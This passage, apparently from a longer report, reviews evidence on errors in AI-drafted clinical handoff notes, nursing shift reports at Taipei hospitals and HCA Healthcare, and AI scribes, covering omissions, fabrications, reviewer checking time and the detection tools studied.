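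The raters had the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the notes available to the model, which came from an earlier hospital stay. They could not confirm anything the treating physician had learned by talking to the patient that day, and might have marked it as inaccurate. This could explain part of the model's lead, as could the newer model or the much shorter task. Golchini and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes left out key details, so the model may have been better at including them. Still, the result resembles the one from the automatic measures in New York. Both people and software will tend to favour a summary written only from documents if they have nothing else to check it against.

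A ward doctor who receives a handoff note usually knows even less than those raters, who were given the sources and asked to compare them with the note. The doctor may rate the note highly for completeness because it answers every question they thought to ask.

Neither handoff study measured what the ward doctors did next. No ward doctor rated the notes, and nobody followed the patients to see whether a drug was missed or a test repeated. The harm scores from New York are emergency physicians' predictions. Genes and colleagues call for studies that include the recipients' views and clinical outcomes, which seems the right priority. Both studies found errors in real handoff notes, but the effect of those errors on later care has only been inferred.

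### Why a missing fact is harder to find than an invented one

In the blood-thinner case, the day doctor could check the invented scan result because it appeared in the summary, but nothing there showed that the hold on the blood thinner had been left out. To find an omission, a reader has to go through the record without knowing what to look for, and recognise the missing fact as important when they come to it.

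Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five fabrications. In another, 47 per cent of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42 per cent had fabrications.

It is less clear that people miss omissions more often than other errors in practice. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without editing them. They caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. One possible reason is that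 many of these physicians seem not to have checked the drafts, so it made no difference that an invented line is easier to check than an omission. Replying to a patient's message is a different job from taking over a patient, so the figures may not apply to handoffs.

Software checkers are more uneven in which faults they catch. A common way to check AI notes is to have a second language model compare the note with its source and flag any faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except for one planted error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

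They then measured how often the checking model scored the faulty note lower than the correct version of the same note. Guessing would succeed half the time. The eight versions of the checking model succeeded 79 to 94 per cent of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when facts had been omitted. In real use, there is no correct version to compare against. When given one note at a time, none of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

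Telling the model to look for missing information, rewording its instructions and asking it eight times did little to help. Fox and colleagues think this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. The main tests also did not let it reason before answering. With more reasoning, its success rate on omissions rose from 57 to 67 per cent for one set of instructions, but it also got better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap did not close.

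The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they recommend their own remedy. An independent study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), supports their diagnosis, though on a different task. The study tested whether language models could tell complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots. On one of its two data sets, the best result was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

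### Giving the software a list to check

Fox and colleagues had more success when they turned one open question into many narrow ones. Their pipeline works in this order:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. A model checks whether each fact appears in the note.
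4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The last step matters because a typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes an overall score for completeness. In one part of the test set, an average score caught 7.6 per cent of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts, applied to the same results at the same rate of false alarms, caught 20.6 per cent.

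On the full test set, the pipeline caught 24.6 per cent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete ones. A cheaper version, which told a single model to list the facts and check them in one go, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. The cheaper one also gave only a score, so a doctor would know that something might be missing but not what.

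Both methods did worst when a fact was missing from one section of the note but appeared in another. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. In a handoff note, for example, the stopped blood thinner might appear in the history but not in the plan. Software that finds it in the history will pass the note, and a ward doctor who reads only the plan will still order the drug.

False alarms also rose sharply on 261 notes from commercial products, to 22.4 per cent for the pipeline and 44.2 per cent for the cheaper version. Real notes leave out many things, often for good reason, so a hospital would have to reset the thresholds using its own notes. All of these tests used consultation notes, so any claim about how well the methods would work on handoff notes is an inference.

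### What a detector must know before it can flag an absence

Every summary omits something, so a tool for detecting omissions needs a standard for which facts the next clinician needs, and that standard is hard to define. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details, the grades matched barely more often than chance. Agreement improved greatly once the models had a written grading guide. Researchers have tried several ways to supply such a standard.

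Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had a language model give every sentence in the source record two scores, one for importance and one for how likely the summary was to have left it out. Their software shows the clinician the sentences that score high on both. The researchers, from Stanford and Google DeepMind, set the cut-offs using documents in which a stronger model had already labelled the omissions. For each document, they calculated the fraction of omissions that the software failed to show, and they chose cut-offs to keep the average fraction below 15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies only to the average, so the software can still miss an important fact about a particular patient.

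Across five collections of medical and scientific documents, the software found 89 to 92 per cent of the labelled omissions, but it gave clinicians a lot to read. On one set of hospital records averaging about 360 sentences, it showed the clinician about 236 of them. That is about two-thirds of the record, and a doctor with time to read that much would have little need for the summary.

Bedi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with 75 clinician reviews. Without the software, the clinicians detected 50.4 per cent of the omissions. With it, coverage of omissions rose to 79.0 per cent and the reviews took no longer, but the clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3 per cent. The higher figure seems to include omissions that the software displayed but the clinicians missed. After an error, a log might show that the software had displayed the missing fact to a ward doctor. The doctor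 would then look more to blame than if there had been no software, even if the fact was one of 236 highlighted sentences.

Some of the same Stanford researchers took a cheaper approach in *OmitEHR*. They reasoned that clinicians' existing summaries already showed what clinicians considered important. They had a language model mark which of 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions were reflected in the clinician's summary of the stay, then trained a smaller model to predict this for new patients. The software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences for a patient, checks whether the AI summary covers them and reports any that are missing.

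Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which of two systems had made each one. At least one clinician confirmed 56 per cent of the suggestions from this method as meaningful omissions, compared with 33 per cent when a language model judged importance directly. Both clinicians confirmed only 28 per cent of this method's suggestions and 7 per cent of the other system's, which again suggests how much people differ about what belongs in a summary. The review measured how many suggestions were good, but not how many omissions the software missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per patient. The clinicians also saw no decoy suggestions, so the review did not test how readily they would confirm a bad one.

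Lin and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to any type of summary that clinicians have already written. For handoffs, the choice of training examples would matter. A clinician describing a whole hospital stay may reasonably leave out that a drug was on hold for six hours, because the hold is over by then. A detector trained on such accounts could learn to treat short holds as unimportant, but the hold may be the most important fact in the record for a doctor who takes over during those six hours.

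A fixed handover format can supply some of the missing expectations. Nurses often use SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), and a note with no recommendation is visibly incomplete. Software could also work out which items a particular case requires, much as a nurse expects to hear about blood sugar when the patient has diabetes. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) treat finding what a handoff leaves out as a separate software task. Real handoffs are private and costly to label, so they explore training models on artificial ones written by a language model. Most studies of this kind also test the models on artificial text, and handovers from the end of a busy shift may be messier.

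A detector that compares a note with the record cannot find a decision that nobody wrote down, and software that checks a doctor's read-back against the chart has the same limit. Hartman and colleagues planned to have emergency clinicians, who could notice such a gap, review and edit each draft before it became final. But the ward doctor could not tell from the finished note whether the emergency doctor had read the draft closely or approved it at a glance.

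## AI-written nursing shift reports in Taipei and at HCA Healthcare

Nurses at three hospitals in and around Taipei approve AI-drafted handover documents, and the hospitals' software records how long they spend on each one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, analysed the logs for about 327,000 of these documents from the last three months of 2024. The logs cover far more real handoffs than the emergency department studies did. But nobody graded the documents for accuracy, so the study can describe how nurses handled the drafts but can't measure how many errors remained after approval. The drafts came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026.

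HCA Healthcare, an American company with about 190 hospitals, has built a similar tool with Google. It reports that safety events related to handoffs fell by 83 per cent, but has published very little about how it arrived at that number.

### From the patient list to "Confirm"

Under the old process in Taipei, a nurse gathered each patient's information from several record systems and typed it into a form based on ISBAR, which is SBAR with an extra first step to identify the patient. The nurse then summarized the information as recommendations for the next shift. Nurses had five to seven patients each and spent about an hour on handover, including briefing the incoming nurse.

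Nursing and IT staff at Taipei Medical University, which runs the hospitals, redesigned the process:

1. The nurse picks a patient from a list and clicks the handover button.
2. The software fetches the patient's data from the hospital's record systems, such as those for laboratory results, radiology and blood products.
3. For each section of the document, it sends the relevant data to Gemini with a prompt written for that section.
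4. Gemini drafts the sections and the software assembles them into one document.
5. The nurse reads the draft, makes any changes and clicks "Confirm" to submit it.

Many of the prompts cover a fixed period, such as 48 hours for laboratory results and 24 hours for radiology. If there are no radiology findings from the past 24 hours, the model is instructed to write "No radiology reports available". An incoming nurse could take this to mean that nobody had scanned the patient, even if the patient had a scan two days ago. The model would have followed its instructions, and only someone who already knew about the scan would notice a problem.

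During testing, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team tightened the prompts and required nurses to review every draft, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the software now displays vital signs directly from the record.

That was a sensible decision, but it seems inconsistent with the rest of the design. The hospitals did not trust nurse review to catch an invented temperature, yet they rely on that review for the 12 sections the model still drafts. Several of those sections, including laboratory results, blood products and wound records, also require the model to copy numbers. Chen and colleagues thought the model was more reliable at summarizing written reports, but they did not formally evaluate the text it produced.

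### Who writes the recommendations

The recommendations field used to be blank, so the outgoing nurse had to decide what the next shift should do or watch for. The model now drafts it, using a prompt that specifies "comprehensive nursing care recommendations", including priority interventions, monitoring, preventive measures and anything that needs special attention.

All the prompts also tell the model to use only the data provided and make no inferences. It is hard to see how the model could follow this instruction and still make recommendations, because a recommendation is an inference from the data. The safest response would be standard advice for patients with the same condition.

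Suppose a patient nearly fell at night because he doesn't like to ring for help. A nurse filling in a blank recommendations field might write "check on him every hour, he won't use the bell". If nobody has recorded the near-fall, the model can at best suggest general precautions against falls. The nurse can still add the warning by editing the draft or using the separate blank field for other remarks. But a recommendations field that is already filled in can look finished, so it may not prompt the nurse to think about what to write, as a blank one does.

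HCA has recognised the same difficulty. In Healthcare Brew's *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation* (2024), Michael Schlosser, who leads the company's work on new technology, said that a handoff report depends partly on what the nurse remembers and considers relevant, such as how the patient slept.

### How much time the nurses saved

Chen and colleagues compared September 2024, before the hospitals introduced the tool, with the following three months. They measured the time between the nurse's clicks on the handover button and on "Confirm". The ranges below cover the averages for different shifts and months.

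| Hospital | Minutes per patient before | Minutes per patient after | Drafts that nurses revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei Medical University Hospital | 3.45–4.32 | 2.13–2.54 | 67–86% |
| Wan Fang Hospital | 3.70–4.26 | 1.17–1.78 | 51–81% |
| Shuang Ho Hospital | 3.67–4.09 | 1.74–2.11 | 69–79% |

Across all the documents, the average time fell from about 3.9 minutes to 2.0. In the study's statistical model, which adjusts for hospital and shift, the saving is only 63 seconds. It is not clear why the adjustment would cut the difference almost in half.

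The comparison has other weaknesses. It used only one month of "before" data and had no comparison hospital without the tool. The clock could keep running while a nurse helped a patient or looked something up. The researchers dropped any document that took more than 20 minutes, but shorter interruptions remain in the averages. Taipei Medical University's *Transforming Healthcare with AI* (2025) dates the first use of the tool to July 2024. If some wards were already using it in September, the study would understate the time saved.

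The time nurses took to confirm a document varied widely. On Wan Fang's overnight shift in October, the average was 1.17 minutes and the standard deviation was 1.86 minutes. Since no document can take less than zero minutes, a minority of long ones must have pulled the average up, and nurses probably confirmed most documents in less than the average time.

Earlier claims about the tool were much bolder. The university's publicity said it cut a 6-to-11-minute task to about 10 seconds. An earlier version of the paper, *Integrating a Large Language Model into a Nursing Information System* (2026), reported less than 20 seconds per patient and total savings of more than 8,000 hours a month. The final paper reports that generating a draft takes 9 to 20 seconds on average, so the earlier figures seem to have left out the nurse's review.

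The final paper's estimate of 474 to 981 hours saved a month may be too low, because Chen and colleagues multiplied the minutes saved by the number of patients, but nurses completed about five documents per patient. Counting documents instead gives roughly 1,900 hours a month if each saved 63 seconds, or 3,600 hours if each saved two minutes. Either saving would help hospitals that had too few nurses to keep all their beds open.

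### Six to thirteen seconds per section

The same times give a rough upper limit on how long nurses spent checking. The averages ranged from 1.17 to 2.54 minutes, or about 6 to 13 seconds for each of the 12 AI-drafted sections.

The actual checking time was shorter, because the clock started before the model had produced anything. Subtracting the reported drafting times leaves about 5 to 11 seconds per section, in which nurses also had to make their edits. However, the drafting times equal 15 per cent of the nurse's review time for every hospital, shift and month, so the researchers may have used a formula to divide the total instead of timing each part.

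In six seconds, a nurse can read "No surgical records available" but can't open the laboratory system and compare a table of results. Nurses would not have divided their time equally, though, and they would have had more time for everything else when a patient had no surgery, transfusion or wound.

These averages do not prove that the nurses checked badly, because someone who knows the patient well can review a draft much faster than a stranger could. An outgoing nurse has just spent a shift with the patient and may recognise a wrong statement immediately. The nurse may also have read the test results hours earlier, as they arrived.

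However, the nurse's own observations cover only one shift, while the section on cultures, the tests that identify an infection, goes back six days. For a result from four days ago, the nurse may be relying on an earlier handover document, which another nurse confirmed just as quickly. The old process was slow, but nurses had to open the record systems and collect the results themselves, whereas now they can confirm a summary of a result they have never seen.

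The logs also had no nurse identifiers, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the very short times came from a few nurses who clicked straight through or from nearly everyone on a busy night.

### Why nurses revised most drafts

Nurses changed about 73 per cent of the drafts before confirming them, which is good evidence that they did not simply click "Confirm" every time. An incoming nurse therefore usually received a report that a colleague had worked on, at least briefly.

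The rate is a poor measure of accuracy because the researchers did not classify the changes. Removing a wrong result counts the same as rewording a sentence or adding that the patient slept badly. A draft that a nurse read carefully and found correct also counts the same as one that nobody read.

On Wan Fang's overnight shift in October, nurses revised 81 per cent of drafts and took an average of 70 seconds per document, compared with 51 per cent and 92 seconds on the day shift. More revision did not necessarily mean more time spent checking, and many of the overnight changes must have been small.

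The data also probably contain a mistake. Shuang Ho's counts of revised documents are identical in October and November for all three shifts, although the document totals differ. Excluding that hospital hardly changes the overall rate, which becomes 72 per cent.

Houston Methodist's *From Paper to AI* reports a very different result at a Texas hospital system, where AI-generated patient summaries needed edits less than 5 per cent of the time. The Texas summaries may have been much better, staff there may have checked them less, or the two systems may have counted edits differently. A summary can go unedited and still be incomplete, like those in which Lin and colleagues found omissions.

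The Taipei hospitals kept both the draft and the confirmed version of each document, and Chen and colleagues plan to compare them to see what nurses change. Knowing how often nurses corrected a fact, and in which sections, would be far more useful than knowing the overall revision rate. The saved versions could also serve as evidence after an error.

### What a nurse accepts by clicking

When a nurse clicks "Confirm", a model's draft becomes that nurse's handover document. Official guidance generally holds the person who confirms a text responsible for it. But the click shows only that the nurse approved the document at a certain time, not which sections they read or what they compared them with.

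A nurse can click "Confirm" without looking at the patient, the record or even most of the draft, so the click is weaker evidence of a check than the joint inspection and signature required on Piper Alpha would have been.

The outgoing nurse clicks to accept the wording, but Chen and colleagues describe no step in which the incoming nurse agrees to take over the patient. The two nurses still talk, and the incoming nurse may well ask about anything that seems odd. Chen and colleagues did not observe those conversations, so any errors the nurses caught or missed in them are unknown.

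The hospital can find a recurring fault more easily than any nurse can. A nurse who sees a handful of drafts per shift might dismiss a missing culture result as a one-off, but the hospital has hundreds of thousands of drafts and could discover that the model regularly omits such results. If it never checks, the nurse who confirmed the document in a minute or two will have to explain an omission that the hospital could have predicted.

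Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover* that nurses should remain responsible for clinical decisions, while their employers should have to ensure that the systems are safe and properly tested. This division of responsibility seems fair, but a "Confirm" button records only the nurse's part.

HCA Healthcare's *Week 3 Huddle Card*, an undated guide for hospital units starting to use the tool, places the click at a different point. It tells the outgoing nurse to read the report at the patient's bedside and then press "Complete Handoff". The guide calls for this with every patient, even one who is asleep, and includes safety checks of the equipment and the room.

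This gives others a chance to catch an error before the click. The incoming nurse can ask a question, and a patient who is awake might point out that a doctor stopped one of the listed drugs yesterday. It still falls short of the read-back in I-PASS unless the incoming nurse restates the plan. The guide also sets a target that, by the third week, nurses view 75 per cent of handoffs and mark them complete. That is a reasonable way to encourage use of a new tool, but a unit could meet the target without anyone listening closely.

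### Building HCA's Nurse Handoff

HCA's nurses hand over patients about 60,000 times a day. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes how the two companies developed the tool during 2024. Nurses reviewed the model's output and marked anything inaccurate, missing, repetitive or unnecessary, and the developers used their comments to improve the model. One tester, Samantha Hall, did this three or four times and found the reports a little more accurate each time.

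The tool displays the patient's record beside the AI-generated report and identifies citations for the generated text. This should make a doubtful statement quicker to check than in a system that shows only the finished document, though it does less to help a nurse find an omission.

At one hospital, nurses rated an early version as 86 per cent factual and 90 per cent helpful. HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026), an article in the company's magazine, gives a later score of 95 per cent for factuality, coverage, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness together. Neither company explains how it calculated these percentages. The factuality score of 86 per cent could therefore mean that 14 in every 100 statements were false, or only that 14 in every 100 reports contained one minor mistake.

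### The 83 per cent fall in safety events

The same magazine article, from August 2026, reports that a 2025 study of the tool found that safety events related to shift handoffs fell by 83 per cent. The article does not give the number of events, the length of the study or any comparison group, and HCA does not appear to have published the study elsewhere.

Schlosser gave a similar figure three months earlier in *AI at Scale* (2026), a podcast from the American health policy organisation KFF. HCA was then testing the tool in 12 hospitals. He said that handoff-related reports to HCA's safety reporting system had fallen by 80 per cent, and that many of the reports concerned near misses. If the magazine's figure comes from the same system, it measures how often staff reported problems, not how often patients were harmed.

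Safety reports can fall even if care gets no safer, for example because staff report fewer of the problems they see. Schlosser also said the tool has a button for flagging hallucinations, errors and important omissions. A nurse who would once have filed a safety report about a missing detail might now press the button instead. Unless HCA counts both reports and button presses, its figures would show an improvement even if just as many details went missing. Neither count would include omissions that nobody notices.

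The I-PASS researchers searched for errors themselves and found that they fell by 23 per cent. HCA's figure of 83 per cent covers only events that someone linked to a handoff, so the two are not directly comparable, but a fall that large would still be extraordinary.

An 83 per cent reduction could also come from very few events. A drop from six reports to one would be enough, and that could easily happen by chance.

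Other changes at HCA may have contributed. The American Hospital Association's *Smarter, Safer Hospitals* (2025) describes a wider effort by the company to adopt safety practices from aviation, manufacturing and the military. HCA has also been moving its hospitals to a new record system. It is unclear how much either change affected the hospitals testing the tool. Schlosser warned that a product can succeed in a carefully managed pilot, where everyone is excited about it, and then disappoint elsewhere.

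To judge the figure, readers would need the number of reports and handoffs in each period, results from similar units without the tool, and information on who decided that an event was related to a handoff. If reports of unrelated events also declined in the same units, that would point to less reporting or to some other safety improvement. A search of patients' records could then find errors that staff had missed.

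HCA is unusually well placed to do this. In *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, its chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, told Justice that the company typically pilots an idea in 10 or 15 hospitals and expands it after seeing a benefit with "absolute statistical certainty". If HCA has such evidence for Nurse Handoff, it should publish it. It could also choose at random which hospitals receive the tool first and compare them with those still waiting.

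### What nurses like about it

The nurses' accounts are more persuasive than the safety figure, at least as evidence that the tool makes their work easier. Gladys Dushane, a nursing leader at an HCA hospital in Florida, told the company's magazine that nurses spent less time searching charts and trying to recall details at the end of a shift. Others liked having the reason for admission and any pending tests in one place, and being able to answer families' questions.

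Becker's Hospital Review's *Google-powered nurse handoff gains traction at HCA* reports that 89 per cent of nurses testing an early version of the handoff tool found it somewhat or very helpful. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* says that nurses on more than 40 units felt more supported, confident and prepared. HCA collected this feedback and chose which nurses to quote, but the benefits are plausible and consistent with the time savings in Taipei. Tired nurses may also forget less if they no longer have to reconstruct 12 hours from memory.

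Feeling confident helps only when the report is right. Nurses elsewhere seem aware of this. Vald, Sermet and colleagues (2025) surveyed nurses at the University of Iowa's health system for *AI-powered nursing handoffs*. The nurses expected AI to be useful in their work but had doubts about its accuracy. Only 108 of the 2,118 nurses contacted took part, so the rest may have felt differently.

Other hospitals are already getting similar tools. *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nurses in the United States can now use an AI agent from the software company Oracle to generate nursing summaries. Schlosser expects that most health systems would struggle to afford development and testing like HCA's. A small hospital that buys a finished product may therefore have to trust the vendor's claims about how often the product makes mistakes, and rely on its own nurses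 to catch them.

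## AI scribes and discharge summaries: how errors reach the next clinician

The Taipei software drafted handover documents from information already in the record. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a clinical conversation and drafts the note, helps create the record itself. Colleagues who were not in the room then read the note, copy parts of it and feed it into other AI summaries.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. In one case, a clinician chose a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes drafted notes in which the patient had received the spica.

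The study used no real patients, but in a clinic this mistake could reach other clinicians. The doctor might skim the draft, see that it mentions a splint, and sign it. Two weeks later, a physiotherapist might open the record and wonder why the patient is wearing a brace instead. The doctor chose the brace and could easily have caught the error, but the physiotherapist has only the signed note and whatever the patient remembers.

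### From speech to draft

An AI scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe a recording, then a language model to select from the transcript and arrange the result as a note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of this technology and found errors at both steps. In one test on narrated orthodontic records, a speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. Systems also often misheard or dropped short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's only answer to a question. Error rates were higher for non-native English speakers, and higher for Black patients than for white patients.

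If the transcript is wrong, the language model can summarize it accurately and still produce a false note. Software that checks the note against the transcript will not detect the error.

A scribe also can't record what nobody says aloud. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues interviewed ten first-year doctors in Ireland who had used a scribe called Heidi on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds (*Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, 2026). The doctors said that teams leave a lot unspoken on rounds, and that they would have to get used to saying aloud, for example, whether a patient was on antibiotics. Some thought this would improve the rounds.

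The doctors interviewed were impressed by how much detail the scribe captured, even with a pager going off, but they had also seen it make mistakes. One found "axial dressing" where the team had said Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, and others worried about wrong doses and vague follow-up times. All of the doctors were new to ambient scribes and the rounds were staged, so the interviews are better evidence of what doctors expect than of how often scribes fail on a real ward.

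One participant liked the idea that a doctor who had missed part of a round could log in and see "exactly what was said and decided". This would help a team that splits up to cover several wards. But the absent doctor would be relying on the note to be accurate and complete, and would be poorly placed to notice if it wasn't.

### How many errors the drafts contain

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through each of the three scribes in June and August 2026. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 American clinic visits and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, so there were 565 notes in all.

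A language model searched every note for possible errors. Two models from different companies then read the note and transcript and tried to refute each suggestion, with a third model settling disagreements. Of 5,898 suggested errors, 618 survived, and 31.3 per cent of notes contained at least one. The main types were:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 33.5% | A heart tracing that staff still had to arrange appears as done that day |
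| Addition | 29.3% | A telephone consultation produces findings from a physical examination |
| Omission | 23.1% | A patient answers a question about allergies, but the note records a prescription and no allergy status |

Most of the other errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. The wrong information included misattributions, such as a grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's. All 18 errors in that group came from one scribe and one consultation, so they are weak evidence of how common such mix-ups are.

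Some errors, such as the one about the heart tracing, cause more problems for the next clinician than for the one who signs. The doctor who asked for the test may remember that it is still outstanding, but a colleague who takes over will look for a result instead of booking the test.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding errors involving invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8 per cent.

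Even this lower figure depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction to the checking model, it upheld 79.0 per cent of the suggested errors instead of 9.3 per cent. The share of those notes with at least one error rose from 28 to 97 per cent. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed samples and upheld 32 of 33 errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected suggestions to be real errors. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a suspected error. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that errors are common, but they have published their prompts and all 618 findings for others to check.

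Differences in method could also explain why published studies disagree so much about omissions, which make up 54 to 86 per cent of errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues cite. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study, which had ties to a vendor, doctors found invented content in 1.47 per cent of note sentences and omissions in 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences. If each note had 40 sentences, the first rate would mean about six invented sentences in every ten notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7 per cent of the omissions.

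Physicians can check a note against their own memory of the visit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped them write during July and August 2024. Fox and colleagues reported that accidental omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18 per cent of the rated notes. The physicians could notice a missing fact even if no recording had captured it, but not if they had forgotten it themselves.

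### What doctors gain from scribes

The best evidence on time and burnout comes from two randomised trials. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual care for two months. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla compared with usual care. The 1.7 per cent fall with DAX could have been due to chance. Physicians in both scribe groups reported less burnout and a lighter workload, although they used the scribes in no more than about a third of visits.

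The other trial gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin access to a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website for researchers, reports a 20 per cent reduction in burnout that lasted for the rest of the trial. Clinicians in both this trial and the Los Angeles one knew when they had the scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have influenced their answers.

Time savings elsewhere have been modest too. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five American hospitals over more than two years that linked scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, about 10 per cent. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pooled several studies, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty because the combined result is compatible with anything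 from a large saving to an increase in time spent.

The time and burnout figures don't measure whether the notes were accurate. The Los Angeles researchers surveyed physicians about accuracy, and the average answer was that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". 24x7 Magazine reports that the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The survey could include only errors that physicians noticed. The time savings would shrink if physicians checked the drafts more carefully.

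### How many errors the signer catches

*From authoring to editing*, an article about training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that clinician review protects patients only if clinicians do the review and are good at finding errors. It argues that the published evidence establishes neither.

The most direct way to test whether doctors catch errors in an AI scribe's notes is an experiment with planted errors. In the closest example, a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. A doctor signing a scribe's note might catch more, having just taken part in the conversation.

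People do not always use the evidence they have. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. All of them could see the mammograms. Reading an image is a different skill from checking a note, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an AI scribe that performs well for its first few weeks could build the same kind of trust.

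The evidence on human review is more encouraging for speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. One possible reason is that speech recognition often produces an odd phrase, like "the axial dressing", which makes a reader stop, whereas a language model's mistake is more likely to be a sensible sentence about something that didn't happen.

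Outside experiments, researchers have to rely on what doctors report or how they edit the drafts. The clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* estimated that they verified about 70 per cent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The paper acknowledges that some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages.

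Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of a working patient portal, where errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies gave physicians more editing to do. The editing suggests that physicians catch some faults, but we can't tell from it what proportion they caught, because nobody had planted the errors.

The person who signs a note may not have heard the conversation it records. One of the junior doctors in Ireland suggested that a single intern could check and print the notes from the whole round so that the others could get on with urgent jobs. The idea is understandable when 15 patients need notes, but if the team had split up, that intern would be approving notes on bedside conversations they hadn't heard. They could then be held responsible for an error that only their colleagues could recognise.

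None of these experiments included a colleague who opens the signed note a week later. That reader has no memory of the visit and sees that another clinician has signed the note, so they may well check it less than the signer did. They sometimes have new evidence, such as a recent test result or the patient in front of them, but how often this leads them to discover an error is unknown.

### How copying makes an error look confirmed

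Doctors were repeating one another's mistakes long before language models arrived, because copying yesterday's note is quicker than writing a new one. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) found that copied text rose from 42 per cent of residents' notes in 2017 to 56 per cent in 2022 at an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon.

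A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes from 2022 against medication records, signed orders, radiology reports and other sources. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86 per cent). Of the errors, 61 per cent were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28 per cent contradicted what had happened. One plan listed a sedating drug as on hold while the patient was still receiving it. The remaining 11 per cent were statements that were no longer true.

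In 79 of the notes (46 per cent), some of the copied text came from another author. In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from another author. A reader would assume that the doctor who signed the note had examined the patient and made those findings.

The study does not prove that copying caused all 521 errors. Only one person reviewed the notes, and typed text was hidden, so some facts counted as missing may have appeared there. The researchers also didn't count errors in typed text for comparison. Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text, as one would expect if copying caused them, but omissions and contradictions were not. Clinicians' own accounts give some evidence that copying contributes to errors. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, they admitted to forgetting to update copied text, especially when things were hectic.

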